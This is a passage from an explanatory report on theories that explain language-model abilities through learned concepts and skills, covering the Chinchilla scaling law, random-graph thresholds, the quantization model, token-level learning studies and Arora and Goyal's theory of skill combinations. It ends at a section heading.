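# How language models acquire skills from text: theories based on concepts

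## What the theories set out to explain, and the ideas they use

A language model is a neural network, a large adjustable mathematical function, that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers train it on a lot of text, and the basic form of training rewards only better prediction. Yet models trained this way learn to do arithmetic, answer exam questions and follow instructions, and larger models can do things that smaller ones cannot. Since 2023, a few researchers have tried to explain how prediction leads to these abilities. Their theories assume that a model learns small, separate units of knowledge from text, that these units make up skills, and that skills combine to solve tasks. The researchers use these assumptions and probability theory to derive how ability should grow with the size of the model and the amount of text.

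The papers use different terms and definitions for what a model learns. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the smallest unit a quantum, a piece of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) calls the unit a "skill", which texts require directly and at which a model can be partly competent. In *A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024), a skill is all-or-nothing, like a quantum, and counts as learned once the learner can tell whether any given text involves it. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) separates "concepts", which the model learns from texts, from skills, which it builds out of concepts.

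From here on, a concept is the smallest unit a model learns from text, and it is either learned or not. A skill is an ability built from concepts and, at higher levels, from simpler skills. The papers from 2023 and April 2024 have no separate layer of concepts, so when they are discussed, "skill" (or "quantum") has the meaning given in each paper.

### Predicting the next token

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Fragments allow one model to handle every human language as well as formulae and computer code. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training compares those probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, which are used from here on, the penalty is 0 at probability 1, 0.69 at 1/2,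 and 4.6 at 1/100. The average penalty over a body of text is called the cross-entropy loss, usually just "the loss".

Part of this loss is nobody's fault. Suppose that after some sentence half of all writers would go on with "tea" and half with "coffee". The best possible model gives each word probability 1/2 and still pays 0.69 on average, because the writers themselves are unpredictable. That unavoidable part is the entropy of language. A worse model, one that gives "tea" 90% and "coffee" 10%, pays 0.11 half of the time and 2.30 the other half, or 1.20 on average. The difference between 1.20 and 0.69, about 0.51, is excess entropy: the part of the loss that better modelling could remove. In general, if p(w) is the true probability of the next word w and q(w) the model's,

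expected loss = Σ p(w) log(1/p(w)) + Σ p(w) log(p(w)/q(w)),

where the first sum is the entropy and the second, which is never negative, the excess entropy.

Arora and Goyal connect the second sum to understanding with an old example of Terry Winograd's, in which city councilmen refuse some demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence". A human reader asked who feared violence is certain that it was the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is log 1, or zero. A model split 50-50 between councilmen and demonstrators, as models were around 2016, has a cross-entropy of log 2, or 0.69, all of which is excess. Ambiguous pronouns are common in English, so a model that cannot resolve them will have excess entropy in many places. Reducing the excess should therefore make such misunderstandings rarer.

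The training text shows which word came next but not how sure a person would have been of it. So, as Arora and Goyal point out, nobody can compute the excess from the text alone, and estimates of it have to come from human judgements or extrapolation.

### The Chinchilla law

The extrapolation that most of the theories rely on dates from March 2022. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at the company DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. To the final losses they fitted a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

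L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 estimates the entropy of language. (Arora and Goyal, and some who follow them, print it as 1.61 instead of the original 1.69.) The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data, so together they estimate the excess entropy.

Training also costs computation. For each token, a network does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, which is 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, as Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, set out. That makes 6N operations per token and a total training cost of

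C = 6ND.

Hoffmann and colleagues took this approximation from 2020 work by Kaplan and colleagues. They also counted operations in more detail for six model sizes, and the results were within about 10% of the approximation.

If C is fixed, doubling the number of parameters halves the number of tokens the model can be trained on. The compute-optimal choice is the split that gives the lowest loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They estimated about 20 training tokens per parameter, for instance 20.2 billion tokens for a model of 1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for one of 67 billion. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so with a hundred times the computation, the compute-optimal model should be ten times larger and trained on ten times as much text.

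They tested the rule with the same amount of compute that DeepMind had used to train Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. For that compute, 5.76 × 10^23 operations, C = 120N² gives 69 billion parameters. They trained a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried. The fitted formula also gives Chinchilla a lower excess entropy, 0.25 compared with 0.30 for Gopher.

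The rule has held up better than the formula. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and showed that the printed formula fits them badly. It gives a recommended ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicts with the model the 2022 team had built. The optimisation routine had stopped too early, as the original team confirmed, and rounding made the problem worse. The corrected fit has an entropy term of 1.82 and gives a ratio of about 20. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found three possible interpretations of how the 2022 team had counted parameters, which differ by up to 15.2%, and got a ratio of about 20 under each.

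The correction matters more for a theory based on excess entropy, because it lowers Chinchilla's excess from 0.25 in the printed formula to about 0.16. But Arora and Goyal say they need only the general shape of the law, in which the excess falls as a power of N and D, and the correction doesn't change that shape.

Training on 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget, but this figure leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train many small models on far more tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to use. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite gains beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter.

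### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

The published formula predicts that multiplying both Chinchilla's parameters and its data by ten, which takes a hundred times the compute, would reduce the loss from 1.94 to 1.81, or about 6%. Arora and Goyal argue that this small reduction can make a visible difference because most of the loss is entropy, which no model can remove. The excess above entropy falls from 0.25 to 0.12, so by this measure the model makes about half as many avoidable errors.

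That explains why scale matters, but halving is still gradual, and some abilities did not seem to appear gradually. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022) describes general performance as predictable from scale, while performance on a specific task can change abruptly. A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump only at 68 billion. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla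 still scored at chance at their largest sizes, while Google's PaLM scored above chance at 540 billion.

These sizes apply to models from 2020 to 2022, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower them. Some researchers also hold that the jumps come from how the tests are scored. Wei and colleagues had looked into this on six of the tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving at sizes where accuracy stayed flat. This earlier improvement did not allow them to predict at what size accuracy would start to rise.

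A theory of learning therefore has to produce a smooth curve and abrupt ones from the same process. Nayak and Varshney also want the theory to predict the equal growth of model and data, as well as plateaus, which are ranges of model size over which accuracy on a task hardly rises.

### Why concepts, and why graphs

Gradient descent trains a model by changing its parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss on the latest batch of text. In principle, everything the model can do follows from those steps, but Arora and Goyal think that explaining emergence by analyzing them mathematically looks very hard. They also see a difficulty in defining "skill". Linguists and logicians have formal accounts of grammar, conversation and reasoning, but nobody has combined these into a single account and connected it to next-word prediction.

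The theorists assume that units of knowledge exist, without listing them, and that some simple rule determines which texts teach which units. Arora and Goyal take the loss law as given and derive their results from it. Liao and colleagues, and later Nayak and Varshney, replace gradient descent with a stylised learning rule. These simplifications make the mathematics solvable and independent of the details of any network. But the derivations don't support the central assumption that knowledge comes in separate pieces, so evidence for it has to come from experiments on trained models.

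Most of the theories use bipartite graphs. A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. In a bipartite graph, there are two kinds of node, and every link joins a node of one kind to a node of the other. Here, one kind is text pieces, which are stretches of training text treated as single units, and the other is concepts (skills, in the earlier papers). A link means that the text piece involves the concept.

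In a small example, a graph has three texts on the left (a recipe, a physics exercise and a football report) and four concepts on the right (fractions, temperature, pressure and the offside rule). The recipe is linked to fractions and temperature, the exercise to temperature and pressure, and the report only to the offside rule. The degree of a node is its number of links, so the recipe and the exercise have degree 2 and the report has degree 1. Among the concepts, temperature has degree 2 and the others have degree 1.

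This small drawing is enough to fix the notation:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| T | number of text pieces in the training data | 3 |
| R | number of concepts the model has room for | 4 |
| T/R | texts per concept | 0.75 |
| c | concepts per text, on average | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |

Each of the five links has one end on each side, so the average degree of a concept is c × T/R, which is 1.25 in this example. Liao and colleagues use R for the ratio of texts to skills, which is T/R in this report's notation.

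The symbols also correspond to quantities in the Chinchilla law. Nayak and Varshney assume that the number of parameters N is proportional to R and that every text piece has the same number of tokens, which makes D proportional to T. The number of tokens per parameter is therefore proportional to the number of texts per concept.

Nobody can draw the real graph, because its concepts are unknown and it includes billions of texts. The theorists use a random graph instead, choosing at random which concepts each text involves while keeping the average at c. Large random graphs behave very regularly, and one of these regularities produces the abruptness that the theories need.

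The drawing has two connected pieces, since no path of links leads from the football report to the recipe. A fourth text, about a match played in a heatwave, with links to offside and temperature, would join them. In large random graphs, many such mergers happen over a small increase in the number of links. In the simplest case, all nodes are of one kind and every pair has the same small chance of a link. Let d be the average degree. Starting from any node and following its links, one reaches d new nodes on average, then d² more, and so on. With d = 0.5, the search reaches two nodes on average, counting the first, and even among a million nodes the largest piece has only a few dozen. Once d exceeds 1, the search can continue without end, and a giant component appears, which is a connected piece that contains a fixed share of all the nodes however large the graph is.

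The threshold is thus one link per node on average, a result that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved around 1960. (A link counts for both of its ends, so a million nodes reach the threshold at half a million links.) The share S of nodes in the giant component follows from a short argument. A node is outside it only if none of its links leads in, which happens with probability e^(−dS), and so

S = 1 − e^(−dS).

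For d of 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. At d = 1.1 the giant component contains 18% of the nodes, at 1.5 it contains 58%, and at 2 it contains 80%. Even if the number of links grows smoothly, the graph goes from scattered fragments to a mostly connected whole within a narrow range of d. In the theories of 2024, the nodes are skills, and a link joins skills that occur together in the training texts. The conditions for a link differ between theories, and so does the exact threshold.

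## Early 2023: skills as separate units learned in order of frequency

The simplest of these theories uses a ranked list of skills rather than a graph. In March 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that a network's knowledge comes in separate quanta and that its loss depends only on which of them it has learned. A quantum might be a fact, such as the capital of Peru, or a procedure, such as adding two numbers. Some quanta help with prediction more often than others, so a well-trained network should learn them in order, starting with the most useful. The theory also assumes that the frequencies of use follow a power law, in which the frequency falls by the same factor every time the rank doubles. Word frequencies roughly follow such a law, known as Zipf's law.

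On these assumptions, the loss curve can be smooth even though the network acquires each quantum all at once. There are many quanta, and most affect only a tiny share of the text, so the average loss shows no visible steps.

### From frequencies to exponents

Number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and let p_k be the share of tokens whose prediction relies on the k-th. The power law is

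p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ,

where α is a positive number and ζ is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose that every token relies on exactly one quantum, and that the model's average loss on a token is B if it lacks the quantum and A if it has it. After the first n quanta, the loss is

L_n = A + (B − A) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that rely on something the model has not learned yet. For large n, an integral from n to infinity approximates the sum of k^−(α+1) well, and it equals n^−α / α. The result is

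L_n − A ≈ (B − A) / (αζ) × n^−α.

The loss above the floor A therefore falls as a power of the number of quanta, with exponent α. (If the loss on unlearned tokens is higher for rarer quanta, as seems likely, Michaud and colleagues still get roughly a power law, with a slowly varying logarithmic correction.)

For α = 0.34, the sum ζ is 3.54. The most used quantum is needed for 28% of tokens, and the thousandth for one token in 37,000. A model with the first 1,000 quanta lacks the quantum needed for 7.9% of tokens, and a model with the first 10,000 lacks it for 3.6%. Each tenfold increase in n reduces the removable loss to 46% of its previous value.

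If we assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, then n is proportional to the model's total number of parameters N, and the loss above the floor falls as N^−α.

Data works differently, because rare quanta need more text. Assume that the network learns a quantum once the training data contain some fixed number τ of tokens that rely on it. Among D tokens, about D × p_k rely on the k-th quantum, so the last one learned is the n for which D × p_n = τ. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), this gives

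n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and so L − A ∝ D^−(α/(α+1)).

With α = 0.34, ten times as many parameters give ten times as many quanta, but ten times as much data gives only 5.6 times as many. The data exponent is 0.34/1.34, or 0.25. If training passes over the data only once and the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency, the same exponent applies to training steps.

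The Chinchilla formula has exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, so the prediction looks close. But the theory also implies a different way to divide compute between parameters and data. To avoid wasting capacity or text, a model should have room for as many quanta as it can learn from the data, so D should grow as N^(1+α), here N^1.34. With 100 times the compute, a model should then have about 7 times as many parameters and train on 14 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended ten times as many of each. If the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters, it would be about 85 at 70 billion.

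The agreement on the exponent is also weaker than it looks. The model predicts that the exponent for data, α/(α+1), is smaller than the exponent for parameters, α, but Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit has exponents of about 0.37 for data and 0.35 for parameters. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from a range of earlier studies and found that most of the measurements in one large set had the smaller exponent for data, as predicted. They judged the evidence as a whole too messy to support or contradict the model.

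### A toy problem with known quanta

Nobody knows the quanta of real text, so Michaud and colleagues first built a problem, multitask sparse parity, whose units they chose themselves. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. Each subtask uses three fixed positions among the other 100 bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of those three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a subtask uses positions 4, 31 and 77, and the bits there are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0. The frequencies of the subtasks follow the power law with α = 0.4, so the most common subtask makes up about a third of the inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000.

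They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. In other runs, they varied the training set from 10,000 to 5 million examples. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, and the networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly, close to a power law. This shows the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure.

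The exponents matched the theory less well. The number of steps needed to learn a subtask scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of the predicted −1. The network therefore learned rare subtasks earlier than predicted, and the exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of 0.29. The parameter exponent was below α for small values of α and above it for large ones, perhaps because a network's size affects how well it trains as well as how much it can hold. The data exponent was too high when α was small. The team suspected this was because they stopped training when the average test loss was lowest, before the network had learned some subtasks that it could still have learned. When they included those subtasks, the number learned grew with the data approximately as predicted.

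Parity also suits the theory unusually well because partial knowledge doesn't improve predictions. A network that has found two of the three relevant positions can still only guess. Much of what a language model learns, such as the usual tone of a legal letter, presumably improves its predictions even when only partly learned.

### Looking for quanta in language models

To study real text, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI had trained on about 300 billion tokens. They recorded the loss on each of about 10 million test tokens for models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and back).

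In the parity problem, losses fall into two groups because a network either solves an input or guesses, but Pythia's losses did not divide this way. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but tokens with losses of about 3.5 to 7 contributed most of the average loss. The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, while on most it improved at several sizes. The team borrowed terms from genetics, calling the first kind of token "monogenic", since one quantum would explain it, and the rest "polygenic". They had only one training run per size, so they could not rule out that some of the sharp drops were noise.

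They then tried to find the quanta directly by comparing gradients. The gradient for a token gives the change in each parameter that would most improve the model's prediction of it. If two predictions rely on the same internal mechanism, their gradients should point in similar directions. The team took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, leaving out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text, and used an algorithm to group them by the similarity of their gradients. When the algorithm sorted the tokens into 400 groups, many of the groups were coherent. In one, the model was continuing numerical sequences, and the number to predict was different each time. Most groups involved only one predicted token, but the model was usually predicting it for a consistent reason.

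If these groups are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law. Across the six smaller Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083. (This is much lower than Chinchilla's 0.34, mainly because fits of this kind treat the whole loss as a power law, without a separate term for entropy.) Given an exponent of 0.083, group sizes should fall with rank to the power −1.08. The team measured a slope of −1.24 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two values are compatible.

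This is weak support for the theory. A slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, at which a tenfold larger model would remove 42% of the removable loss, compared with 17% for α = 0.083. A method that can't distinguish these two cases can't test the theory closely. The team also ran the method on the parity problem and got a slope of about −1.1, when the true slope was −1.4.

Michaud and colleagues thought their riskiest assumption was that everything a model learns is discrete. Predictions of most tokens improve gradually, and they conceded that a smooth underlying process might explain this more simply than many small hidden steps. They also noted that larger networks learn more from the same data, while in their theory extra parameters only add room for more quanta. Some quanta may also depend on others, they added.

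The theory nevertheless offers an explanation of emergence. Performance on a task should jump if the task depends on one quantum, or on several ranked close together, and should rise gradually if its quanta are spread across the ranking. In principle, one could forecast when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text.

### Why a skill arrives suddenly, and what it waits for

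The 2023 model assumes that learning is all-or-nothing. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An Exactly Solvable Model for Emergence and Scaling Laws*, derived the suddenness from gradient descent. Their model gives each skill a strength, which is the product of two adjustable numbers, much as a signal in a two-layer network passes through two sets of parameters. Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to the other, so when both are close to zero, neither moves much. If s is the strength as a fraction of its final value, then

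rate of change of s ∝ p_k × s × (1 − s).

The solution is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Starting from s = 0.0001, a skill takes 7.0 units of time to reach 10% of full strength and 4.4 more to reach 90%. The unit of time is proportional to 1/p_k, so a skill that is half as frequent takes twice as long. With a single fitted constant, these curves matched how a real two-layer network trained on sparse parity learned successive skills, whether the researchers increased training time, data or network size. The existence of the skills and their independence are still assumptions.

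In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), including Michaud and Tegmark from the 2023 paper, dropped the assumption that skills are learned independently. They had noticed that some skills start to improve just as others finish improving, like falling dominoes. Their Geometry model represents each skill as a direction in the space of a network's parameters. These directions can overlap, so a training step that improves one skill can help or hinder another. The model produces the domino effect without further assumptions. Their much simpler Domino model assumes that skills are learned strictly one after another.

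The two rules predict different learning times. If one skill is ten times as frequent as another and learning time is inversely proportional to frequency, the rarer skill takes ten times as long to learn. If the skills are instead learned one after the other, and each takes equally long once started, the rarer one is complete after twice the time the frequent one takes. Sequential learning could be one reason why rare subtasks in the parity experiment were learned earlier than the theory predicted, although neither rule alone gives the measured exponent of −0.81. Liu and colleagues also showed that the Geometry model can produce scaling laws like Chinchilla's.

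### A joint law for limited data

In the quantization model, parameters and data both limit the number of quanta a language model learns. The Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for parameters and data, so going from 100 million to 400 million tokens should reduce the loss by the same amount whatever the size of the model. Under the quantization model this can't be right, because a small model that has already learned as many quanta as its parameters allow can't learn more from the extra text.

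Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (June 2026), for the case where text is scarce and computation is plentiful, so models read the same text many times. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of distinct text, from 100 to 400 million tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they tuned the number of passes through the text, the learning rate and the strength of a penalty on large parameter values, which keeps a model from memorising. Larger models benefited more from additional text.

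To describe this, they started from a formula that Michaud derived from the quanta picture in a 2026 essay. With U for the number of distinct tokens,

L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α,

where E, A, B and α are constants to fit. The expression in the outer brackets is the reciprocal of the number of quanta learned, up to a constant factor. Xu and colleagues added a constant ρ that sets how sharply one limit gives way to the other, and named the result SoftQ:

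L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ).

Suppose a model has room for 1,000 quanta and enough text to learn 1,000. With ρ = 1, which gives the earlier formula, it learns 500. With ρ = 2, it learns 707. As ρ grows, the number approaches 1,000, the result under the 2023 assumption that only the tighter of the two limits counts.

They compared four laws, including one for repeated data from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the predicted loss. For the middle column of errors, they fitted each law to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicted the rest. For the last column, they used results from another team, Kim and colleagues.

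| Law | Constants fitted | All 20 runs | Predicting the 400-million-token runs | Kim and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta formula | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta formula roughly halves Chinchilla's error on the 20 runs with one constant fewer, which is good evidence that model size and data limit something in common. This shared quantity need not come in discrete pieces, since any quantity that both can restrict would give a similar formula. SoftQ's estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data is 0.31, far below the 1.69 or 1.82 of the Chinchilla fits, so the law probably describes the range that Xu and colleagues measured better than it describes the limit. They acknowledge that this range is small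 by current standards.

### Following single tokens through training

The claim that a smooth curve hides separate steps got its largest test in the same month. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu followed the loss on individual tokens through more than 110 training runs. To each token's history they fitted a sigmoid,

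loss at time t ≈ final loss + drop / (1 + e^(λ(t − t₀))),

where t₀, the "learning time", marks the middle of the drop and λ its steepness. Time here can mean training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, and they studied all three:

| What varied | Models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | one main run with 1.5 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 290 million parameters, 50 runs | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
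| Model size | 60 models, about 400 million to 6 billion parameters | 10 billion tokens each |

The text was in Chinese and English and included books, scientific papers, mathematics and code. The models in the data runs were mixtures of experts, networks in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 1.5-billion-parameter model was also a mixture of experts. The main text describes it as an ordinary dense network, but the appendix says the main experiments used mixtures of experts.

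In all three cases, many tokens were learned early and fewer and fewer later. The learning times had a long tail close to a power law, as the 2023 theory implies. The drops had much the same shape whenever they happened, so Wang and colleagues could replace each token's drop with one average shape, keep only the learning times, and still reproduce how fast the overall loss was falling at each point. When they repeated this with a small dense network of 19 million parameters, using different mixtures of text and different ways of dividing it into tokens, the reconstruction accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variation.

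Some of the results bear on doubts raised in 2023. In the examples compared across three runs with different random starting points, the loss on the same token dropped at about the same stage each time, so at least those drops were not noise. The models learned frequent tokens earlier on average than rare ones, which is consistent with the quantization model. But learning time also rose steadily with the amount of preceding context needed for a prediction, and the models learned tokens from code and reasoning texts later than tokens from books and web pages, so frequency may not be the only thing that determines the order.

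Wang and colleagues also tested whether changing the data would change the loss curve. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on arithmetic expressions of ten lengths. When all the lengths were equally common, the model still learned the short expressions first, but the average loss fell almost in a straight line, with no clear power law. In another experiment, on real text, they gave more weight to passages containing many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and resumed training at step 2,000. The loss on held-out text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture.

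This is much stronger evidence than the clustering of gradients, but it supports only the narrower claim that the shape of the loss curve depends largely on when tokens are learned. It is harder to tell whether each drop is a single event, because a sigmoid has only one drop, so fitting it to several small improvements turns them into one wide one. Wang and colleagues present the fit as a way to extract the dominant event from noisy data. Michaud and colleagues looked at the unfitted curves across model sizes and saw most tokens improve more than once.

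### One quantum per token

The main weakness of the 2023 theory is its assumption that each token relies on only one quantum, which made its sum easy to calculate. Michaud and colleagues called this assumption likely unrealistic when they used it to group gradients. For example, to work out who "they" are in the sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators, a model needs grammar and some knowledge of why councils refuse permits.

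Once a token needs two quanta, the value of one can depend on the other. Suppose 5% of tokens require both X and Y, and neither helps alone. A model without Y gains nothing from learning X, however often X occurs. Frequency therefore no longer determines the order of learning, and the loss is no longer a simple sum over the missing quanta. Wang and colleagues have to allow for this when explaining the long tail of learning times. In their account, a token may depend on several regularities of language, and the model predicts it well only after learning the last of them.

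The assumption that every prediction uses one quantum also leaves out combinations of skills. A task that mixes two skills either needs its own quantum or falls outside the theory. Arora and Goyal's July 2023 paper started from texts that require several skills at once.

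## Mid-2023: texts that need several skills at once

Understanding Winograd's sentence about the councilmen and the demonstrators requires both grammar and knowledge of the world. In July 2023, Arora and Goyal proposed a theory in which every text similarly requires several skills at once. They study how quickly a model improves at single skills, and at combinations of skills, as its loss falls according to the Chinchilla scaling law.

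### Texts, skills and cloze questions

An unknown process makes each text by picking k skills at random from a long list and producing a passage, between a paragraph and a few pages long, that readers can understand only by using all k skills. Each text therefore has k links in the graph of texts and skills.

A second unknown process adds multiple-choice "cloze" questions to each text at test time. They are named after a procedure that is also popular for testing children's language development. For Winograd's sentence, the question would be "Who feared violence?", with the councilmen and the demonstrators as the options. This format doesn't suit every skill, because the options can reveal the answer. For example, if a question is about an ironic remark, one of its options reveals the irony.

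A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the questions in texts that need that skill. Competence on a pair of skills is the success rate on texts that need both, and larger groups work the same way. A text that needs five skills counts towards five single skills and ten pairs. If the model answers a question about it incorrectly, that counts against all of them, even if only one skill caused the error. The measure therefore underestimates competence, but Arora and Goyal don't have to define what combining skills means.

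### From loss to errors

Arora and Goyal connect competence with the scaling law by assuming that a model's average loss on cloze questions stays within a factor of about 1.1 of its excess entropy in ordinary prediction. Any loss on these questions is avoidable, as in Winograd's example.

They support the assumption with a theorem based on Pinsker's inequality. If the excess entropy at some point in a text is ε, then the probabilities that writers and the model give to any set of next words differ by at most √(ε/2). In the earlier example, writers choose "tea" and "coffee" equally often, while the model gives "tea" 90%. The difference is 0.40, and with ε = 0.51 the limit is 0.51. Arora and Goyal turn this into a cloze question about which of two lists contains the next word. Option (a) lists all the words to which the model gives too little probability, and option (b) lists the rest. They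 then bound the probability of a wrong answer by √(2ε), which is twice the limit from Pinsker's inequality but still valid.

The theorem gives the assumption only limited support. It shows that one suitable question exists, and the paper acknowledges that this question is fairly artificial. Also, the bound on errors is proportional to the square root of ε, so halving ε lowers the bound by only 29%, while the assumption requires the cloze loss to halve as well.

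Finally, Arora and Goyal count a text as an error if the total loss on its questions is at least 1/2. These texts form the error set, and θ is their share of all texts. If the average loss per text is δ, then θ is at most 2δ.

### Why averages are not enough

Suppose that each text needs eight skills, drawn at random, and that 5% of texts are in the error set. The errors can still be concentrated in a few skills, because the model has trained on text from the same source, and where it makes errors can depend on which texts need which skills. With 10,000 skills, any 64 of them appear in about 5% of the texts, so a model that failed on every text needing one of those 64, and on no others, would have an error set of that size.

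The proof therefore has to cover every possible error set. The average alone gives a weak guarantee: if skills fail on 5% of their texts on average, at most a fifth of them can fail on 25% or more. Random-graph theory gives a stronger one, because errors can't concentrate on a large group of skills without affecting others. Suppose a fifth of all skills are weak. On average, 1.6 of a text's eight skills are weak, and only 5.6% of texts have four or more weak skills. Even if the errors fall on the texts with the most weak skills, nearly half of the skills in those texts are not weak.

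Arora and Goyal make this precise by counting. Let M be the number of texts. The number of ways to choose an error set with a share θ of them is about e^(H(θ)M), where

H(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ).

The texts in one such set have kθM links. Now take any group that makes up a share α of the skills. Each link leads to this group with probability α, and the chance that a larger share q of the links does so is about e^(−kθMD), where

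D = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α)).

If kθD is larger than H(θ), this chance is so small that it outweighs the huge number of possible error sets. A random graph then almost certainly contains no error set that does so much damage to any such group. (The number of possible groups hardly matters, because the theory assumes far fewer skills than texts.)

The basic result is Theorem 8. If the model gets a share θ of the texts wrong, then no matter which texts those are, at least a share 1 − α of the skills have at most a share βθ of their texts among the errors. The factor β equals q/α and limits how far the error rates of these skills can exceed the average.

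With θ = 0.05 and k = 8, H(θ) is 0.199 and kθ is 0.4, so D has to exceed 0.496. When α = 0.2, D exceeds this value once q reaches 0.66, which gives β = 3.3 and βθ = 16.5%. Arora and Goyal plot such limits as "performance curves", and their example point is almost the same. At that point, at least 80% of skills have at most 16% of their texts in the error set, so the model succeeds on at least 84% of the texts for each of those skills.

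The guarantee improves when texts need more skills. With the same error set of 5%, the limit for 80% of skills is 21% if texts need four skills, 16.5% if they need eight and 13% if they need sixteen. Arora and Goyal conclude that, at the same loss, a college text should teach skills more effectively than a primary-school text if both kinds follow the same scaling law. They also extend the proof to skills of unequal frequency by replacing a common skill with many copies of itself. Groups that include common skills then reach competence sooner.

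### Pairs, fours and eights

The result on combinations follows from the same theorem. A tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the excess entropy, so in the example the error set shrinks from 5% to 2.5% of texts. If the texts are joined at random into double texts, and a double text counts as an error when either half is one, then at most 5% of double texts are errors. Each double text needs 16 random skills, which form eight random pairs. The theorem therefore applies to pairs of skills with the same numbers as it did to single skills, so at least 80% of pairs have at most 16.5% of their double texts in the error set.

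So after one tenfold step, a model handles pairs of skills as well as it handled single skills before. Groups of four reach that level after two steps and groups of eight after three, as long as texts need at least that many skills. Actual progress could be faster, since the theorem only gives a lower limit. But each step multiplies the computation by a hundred, so groups of four take 10,000 times as much as the starting model.

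Most of these combinations cannot have been in the training data. With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10^14 possible groups of four. A training set of 10 trillion tokens, divided into texts of 500 tokens, has 20 billion texts. If each text needs eight skills, it contains 70 groups of four, so the whole training set contains at most 1.4 trillion different groups, about 0.3% of the total. A model that is competent on even 10% of the groups must therefore handle combinations that were not in its training data.

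Quanta Magazine (2024) connected the theory with the debate over "stochastic parrots". The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced the phrase in a 2021 paper, arguing that language models only recombine text from their training data, without reference to meaning.

### What the argument takes for granted

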